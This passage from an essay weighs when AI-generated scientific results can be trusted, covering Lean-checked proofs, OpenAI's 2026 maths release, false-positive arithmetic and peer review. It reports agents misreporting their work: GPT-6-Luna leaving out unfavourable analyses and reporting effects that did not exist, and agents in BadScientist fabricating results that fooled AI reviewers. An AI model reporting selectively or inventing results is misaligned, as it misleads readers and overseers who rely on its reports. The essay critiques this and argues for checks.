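The best argument that an agent's understanding matters starts from the many decisions behind any empirical result. In the study of powders and mould, the agent finds that one dish dried out over the weekend and has to decide whether to exclude it, whether the dish next to it is also suspect, and whether to report any of this. No protocol covers every such decision, and a paper that listed them all would be unreadable.

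An agent that understands the purpose of the study will leave out a dish that has dried out, because mould grows slowly when it is dry, whichever powder is used. It will also tell the reader if leaving the dish out changes the answer. An agent without that understanding might leave out the same dish because its result doesn't fit the pattern. Both agents could write the same report, word for word, so the reader depends on the agent's actual reason, which she can't see in either report.

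She has some reason to worry about current agents. They often leave evidence unused, and in work by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents that chose one analysis out of many tried to correct for that selection and failed.

The people who run agents also make choices that readers don't see. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of the company's model on about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. An advisory panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according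 to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published neither the prompts nor the model's name.

Leaving out failed attempts does limited harm in mathematics, because they don't affect whether a proof is valid, but it could be disastrous with experiments. If the 4,000 problems had been ineffective drugs, and OpenAI had tested each once at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about 200 would have seemed to work. If a company published only those 200 results, all the results it published would be wrong.

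One weakness of the argument from hidden choices is that understanding a study's purpose enables someone to make those choices well but doesn't make them want to. The junior scientist who made up his data presumably understood what data are for. A scaffold can address the problem more directly by saving every reading and analysis, including unfavourable ones. Very few human laboratories keep records that complete. Somebody still has to read the records and recognise which choices mattered, but it doesn't have to be the agent.

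### Leaving it to the rules

Perhaps trust requires only reliable results and good outside checks. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) contrasts the common assumption that reliability comes from a better model with an older engineering tradition of building it into ledgers, type systems and institutions that make certain errors impossible, whoever does the work. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, a clerk who doesn't know what the company sells still can't record a payment without recording where the money came from. In the study's own experiments, on a single system of agents, some kinds of reliability depended on the model and others on the rules around it.

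We could build rules of this kind into the ion agent's scaffold. The scaffold might reject "silver" until the agent had run two tests that could have ruled silver out, and it might send part of every sample to another laboratory. Clinical trials already work like this, since random assignment protects the result whatever the drug's inventor believes. On this view, the agent doesn't need to understand the study, just as the technician's antibody readings were no worse when she didn't know they were for a vaccine trial.

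Rules work well against errors that somebody has foreseen. Requiring two tests doesn't help if the bottle marked "ammonia" contains water, and the technician was most useful on the morning when the samples had thawed and the protocol didn't cover it. An agent that can't notice such problems needs somebody nearby to notice them.

Both arguments are right about some results, and an agent's understanding matters more the harder its results are to check. We can justify believing a result by its outcome (checking the result itself) or by its process (showing that whatever produced it tends to get things right). If somebody claims to have worked out the combination of a safe, we can try it, and if the door opens, it makes no difference whether she reasoned or guessed. If she claims that the safe will survive a fire, testing the claim could destroy the safe, so we want to know how she reached her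 conclusion.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be among the easiest AI-generated results to trust without knowing whether the AI understands them. A proof written in the language Lean can be checked by a computer, step by step. If Lean accepts the proof, and the statement in Lean correctly expresses the intended theorem, then the theorem is true, whether the proof came from a professor or from a program that strung symbols together at random.

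On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42 percent of the main results have a proof in Lean. For the rest, readers depend on the written argument. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction that failed for the same reason. The company revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will turn out to have errors, possibly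 serious ones, and he worries about those without a Lean version.

The formal proofs may give individual readers little help. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, thought seven were relevant, and found only one had been checked in Lean. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell, who thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was closer to what Townsend suggests, because every result in it had a Lean proof.

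Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one people care about. Goldbach's conjecture, unproved for centuries, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a careless translation left out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would accept a one-line proof. So a person who understands the problem has to read the formal statement. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, although the definitions behind the statement can be long.

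A correct formal theorem also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)^2(x+1),$$

which is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They wrote a faulty proof of this fact, which factorises the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that neither factor is negative. (At $x = 0$ this gives $-1$, when the answer should be $1$.) They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write their argument in Lean. It returned a proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took this as a check on the original argument would have been misled.

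Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function, up to some order $m$, using the derivatives of another function up to order $m + 4$. The closest result in the Lean version is weaker, because it needs derivatives up to order $m + 5$, and it has a different proof. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The main theorem is therefore probably correct, but a mathematician who wants to use that lemma in her own work would have to rely on the paper alone.

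Trust also depends on who can check a result. Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental particles. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is public, other mathematicians can judge the claim only by how reliable the model and the company have been so far, just as they would if nobody could check it.

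### When checking means repeating the study

Many results are harder to check than a formal proof but easier to check than they were to find. Anyone can try the new packing rule on a fresh sequence of parcels. A biologist can test a predicted protein shape in the laboratory, though this may take months. A claim that children who eat a certain diet have less heart disease at sixty is among the hardest to check, because repeating the study properly would outlast the careers of the people who started it.

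For claims like these, most readers have to go by how often such claims are true when they come from such a source. Let $\pi$ be the share of the agent's hypotheses that are true, $s$ the share of true ones that it confirms, and $f$ the share of false ones that it confirms by mistake. The share of its positive results that are true is then

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an agent investigates 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. It confirms 80 of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones, or 45, so 64 percent of its 125 positive results are true. If it instead confirms 30 percent of the false hypotheses, perhaps because it tries several analyses and reports the best, it has 270 false results alongside the 80 true ones, and only 23 percent of its positive results are true.

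One real agent, GPT-6-Luna, reported a significant effect in 97 of 99 trials of a programme that had no effect. If an agent with that false-positive rate tested 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, it would report about 882 false results alongside 100 true ones, even if it never missed a true hypothesis. A positive result would raise the probability that a hypothesis was true only from 10% to about 10.2%.

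Suppose somebody independently checks the 350 positive results from the agent with the 30 percent error rate, and the check passes 90 percent of the true results and 10 percent of the false ones. This leaves 72 true results and 27 false ones, so about 73 percent are true. With this fairly ordinary check, a larger share of the poor agent's results are true than of the careful agent's unchecked results.

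Understanding isn't in the formula, so it can affect the share of positive results that are true only by changing the formula's three quantities. An agent that notices when a control has failed will confirm fewer false hypotheses. One that understands the subject well may choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. For the agent with the 30 percent error rate, raising the share of true hypotheses from 10 to 30 percent would raise the share of positive results that are true from 23 to 53 percent.

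We can measure an AI's error rate only on questions whose answers we already have, and Duede warns that a rate from familiar cases may not hold in new ones. Measuring it may therefore not be enough, even for someone who thinks that only reliability matters. An agent might confirm 5 percent of false hypotheses in the ion exercise and far more with mine water, where an unlisted metal could be present. Evidence that it understands the chemistry would be some reason to expect the rate to hold, as would evidence that it sends odd samples back to a person.

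### Asking the same model twice

Running the agent again is the easiest way to check a result, but it may add very little evidence. If both runs use the same data, both can find the same fluke in it. If both use the same model, they also share its errors. Three of Eulig's agents, all running the same model, justified much the same measure with the same mistaken physics. A reader who counted these as three independent confirmations would have become more confident in a false claim.

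In the example, suppose that a second run of the same model checks the 350 positive results. It again passes 90 percent of the true results, but because it tends to repeat its mistakes, it also passes 80 percent of the false ones. That leaves 72 true results and 216 false ones, so 25 percent are true, only slightly more than the 23 percent before the check.

A different company's model should help more, though the benefit may be limited because companies train their models on much of the same text. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same faults when they repeated an experiment with another company's model. Fresh data from a different instrument would be better, because the model's errors about chemistry can affect how it interprets the data but not what the instrument records.

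Repeated runs still catch careless slips, and if two runs disagree, at least one is wrong. They can also show how a model chooses its analyses, as they did with Luna. Researchers could also measure how far a model's errors overlap by running it twice on questions with known answers and counting how often the second run repeats a mistake from the first.

### What referees can catch

For most papers, peer review is the only outside check before publication, and a referee usually reads only the paper. A referee who checked the statistics in one of Luna's reports would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the analyses that Luna left out.

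It is hard to say how often referees miss such faults in AI-written papers. The three papers by Carl that reviewers accepted may have been sound. Measuring how well referees detect bad papers requires giving them papers known to be bad. *BadScientist* (2025) did this with AI reviewers. An agent wrote papers around invented results, without running any experiments, and the reviewers often gave them scores high enough for acceptance, sometimes after pointing out signs of fabrication. This is a good reason not to leave reviewing to language models, but it is weak evidence about human referees. The human reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study found serious weaknesses in both papers, but they had done original research on the same questions, and few referees know a topic that well.

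Referees are also scarce. OpenAI's release came with a guide of about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the list of abstracts was overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the manuscripts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. If agents produce papers faster than people can read them, referees will have to choose which to read, and they may well choose by the source's reputation. Readers of the papers that referees skip would then have only the source's track record to judge them by.

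Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, suggest dividing peer review between AI and people. AI would check the statistics, code and references, while a human referee, identified to the editor, would evaluate the central argument and take responsibility for the recommendation. This would save referees some time, but it wouldn't reveal analyses left out of the paper unless journals also required the agent's full record.

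### Someone to answer for it

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, requires every author to agree to be accountable for the work. It says journals should not list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the work's accuracy and integrity. These rules don't depend on whether an AI system understands its results, so they would exclude even a system that understood everything in the paper if it had nothing to lose by being wrong.

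Unreported choices are one reason for such rules. A reader who wonders why a table has only eleven dishes when it should have twelve needs somebody to ask. If the result is wrong, somebody has to correct it and warn the people who built on it, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the three manuscripts. An author whose reputation is at stake also has a reason to check the work before publishing it. An agent that existed for a single run can't do any of this afterwards.

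Heidari and Mohseni want a named person to be accountable for every research question and conclusion. She would have to endorse each one for reasons she can state, and have real authority to reject what the AI proposed. They suggest testing her understanding where scientists already test it, such as in examinations, job talks and replies to referees. This is practical because other people can ask a researcher to defend her interpretation, even though they can't observe whether she formed it herself before consulting a chatbot.

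Without such a test, an author can easily satisfy the rules in name only by accepting blame for a paper she couldn't explain, much as an insurance company can take on the cost of a car crash without knowing anything about driving. The reader who asks her about the missing dish will learn nothing. To answer for a result, someone must have something to lose and be able to give reasons for the result. When an agent has done the work and no person has understood it, the author has a reputation to lose but can't give the reasons, which, if they exist, are somewhere in the agent's record. Her signature should then reassure readers much less than that of an author who could defend the paper on her own.

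Heidari and Mohseni allow that AI systems could one day be answerable. Communities decide whom to hold responsible, and have changed their minds before. Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to deny a future system that status if it could take part in the practices by which scientists answer for their claims.

### If AI were better at science

Heidari and Mohseni also argue that people should keep understanding and directing science even if AI becomes more accurate, less biased and more efficient than humans at the core tasks of science. They hold that one indispensable aim of science is a lasting, shared human understanding of the world. Correct results that nobody can explain would not achieve this aim, however useful they were.

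Some argue that it matters whether people understand AI-generated research, for three reasons. Understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets a community notice and correct failures, including those of the AI systems it relies on. And people who don't understand what they are acting on can't contest it, so they can't really decide together what to do with it.

The second reason is persuasive for now, because an AI system shouldn't be the only check on itself. But Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would be weaker if people could independently confirm that AI was reliable and shared their aims. The third reason would still hold. They compare choosing research questions to an election. A perfect forecast of the result would not make voting unnecessary, because the result gets its authority from the citizens who vote. They grant the objection that the public already has little say in research,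 but take it as a reason to give people more.

The most serious objection to requiring human understanding is that people could die waiting for a cure that AI working alone might have found years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment as soon as trials show that it works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. Scientists would label such a finding as verified but not yet understood, and try to explain it later. In an extreme emergency, a society could decide democratically to let research go ahead without requiring that people understand the results. This answers most of the objection, though Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent on finding another.

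If people are to be able to check AI's work in thirty years, today's students also have to learn to do things that AI could do for them. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned to use a new programming library. Those who had help from AI understood the library less well afterwards and didn't save much time.

Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, so a sceptic could say that science has always lost understanding in this way. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in the past somebody else, such as a specialist or an instrument maker, usually still had the knowledge. Their example of a difficult case is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. Appel and Haken proved it with a computer that checked more cases than anyone could survey, and mathematicians argued about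 whether this counted as a proof. They came to accept it partly because people had devised the strategy and understood the program. An AI system might produce a proof whose strategy nobody understands.

It may be hard to establish whether anybody understands the research by asking the people involved. Messeri and Crockett, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists who trust AI to make up for their own limitations can come to believe they understand more than they do. An author might sincerely label a result as understood after reading an agent's clear explanation of it. The what-if questions that Barman and colleagues designed for people and machines would be a reasonable way to check whether she was right.
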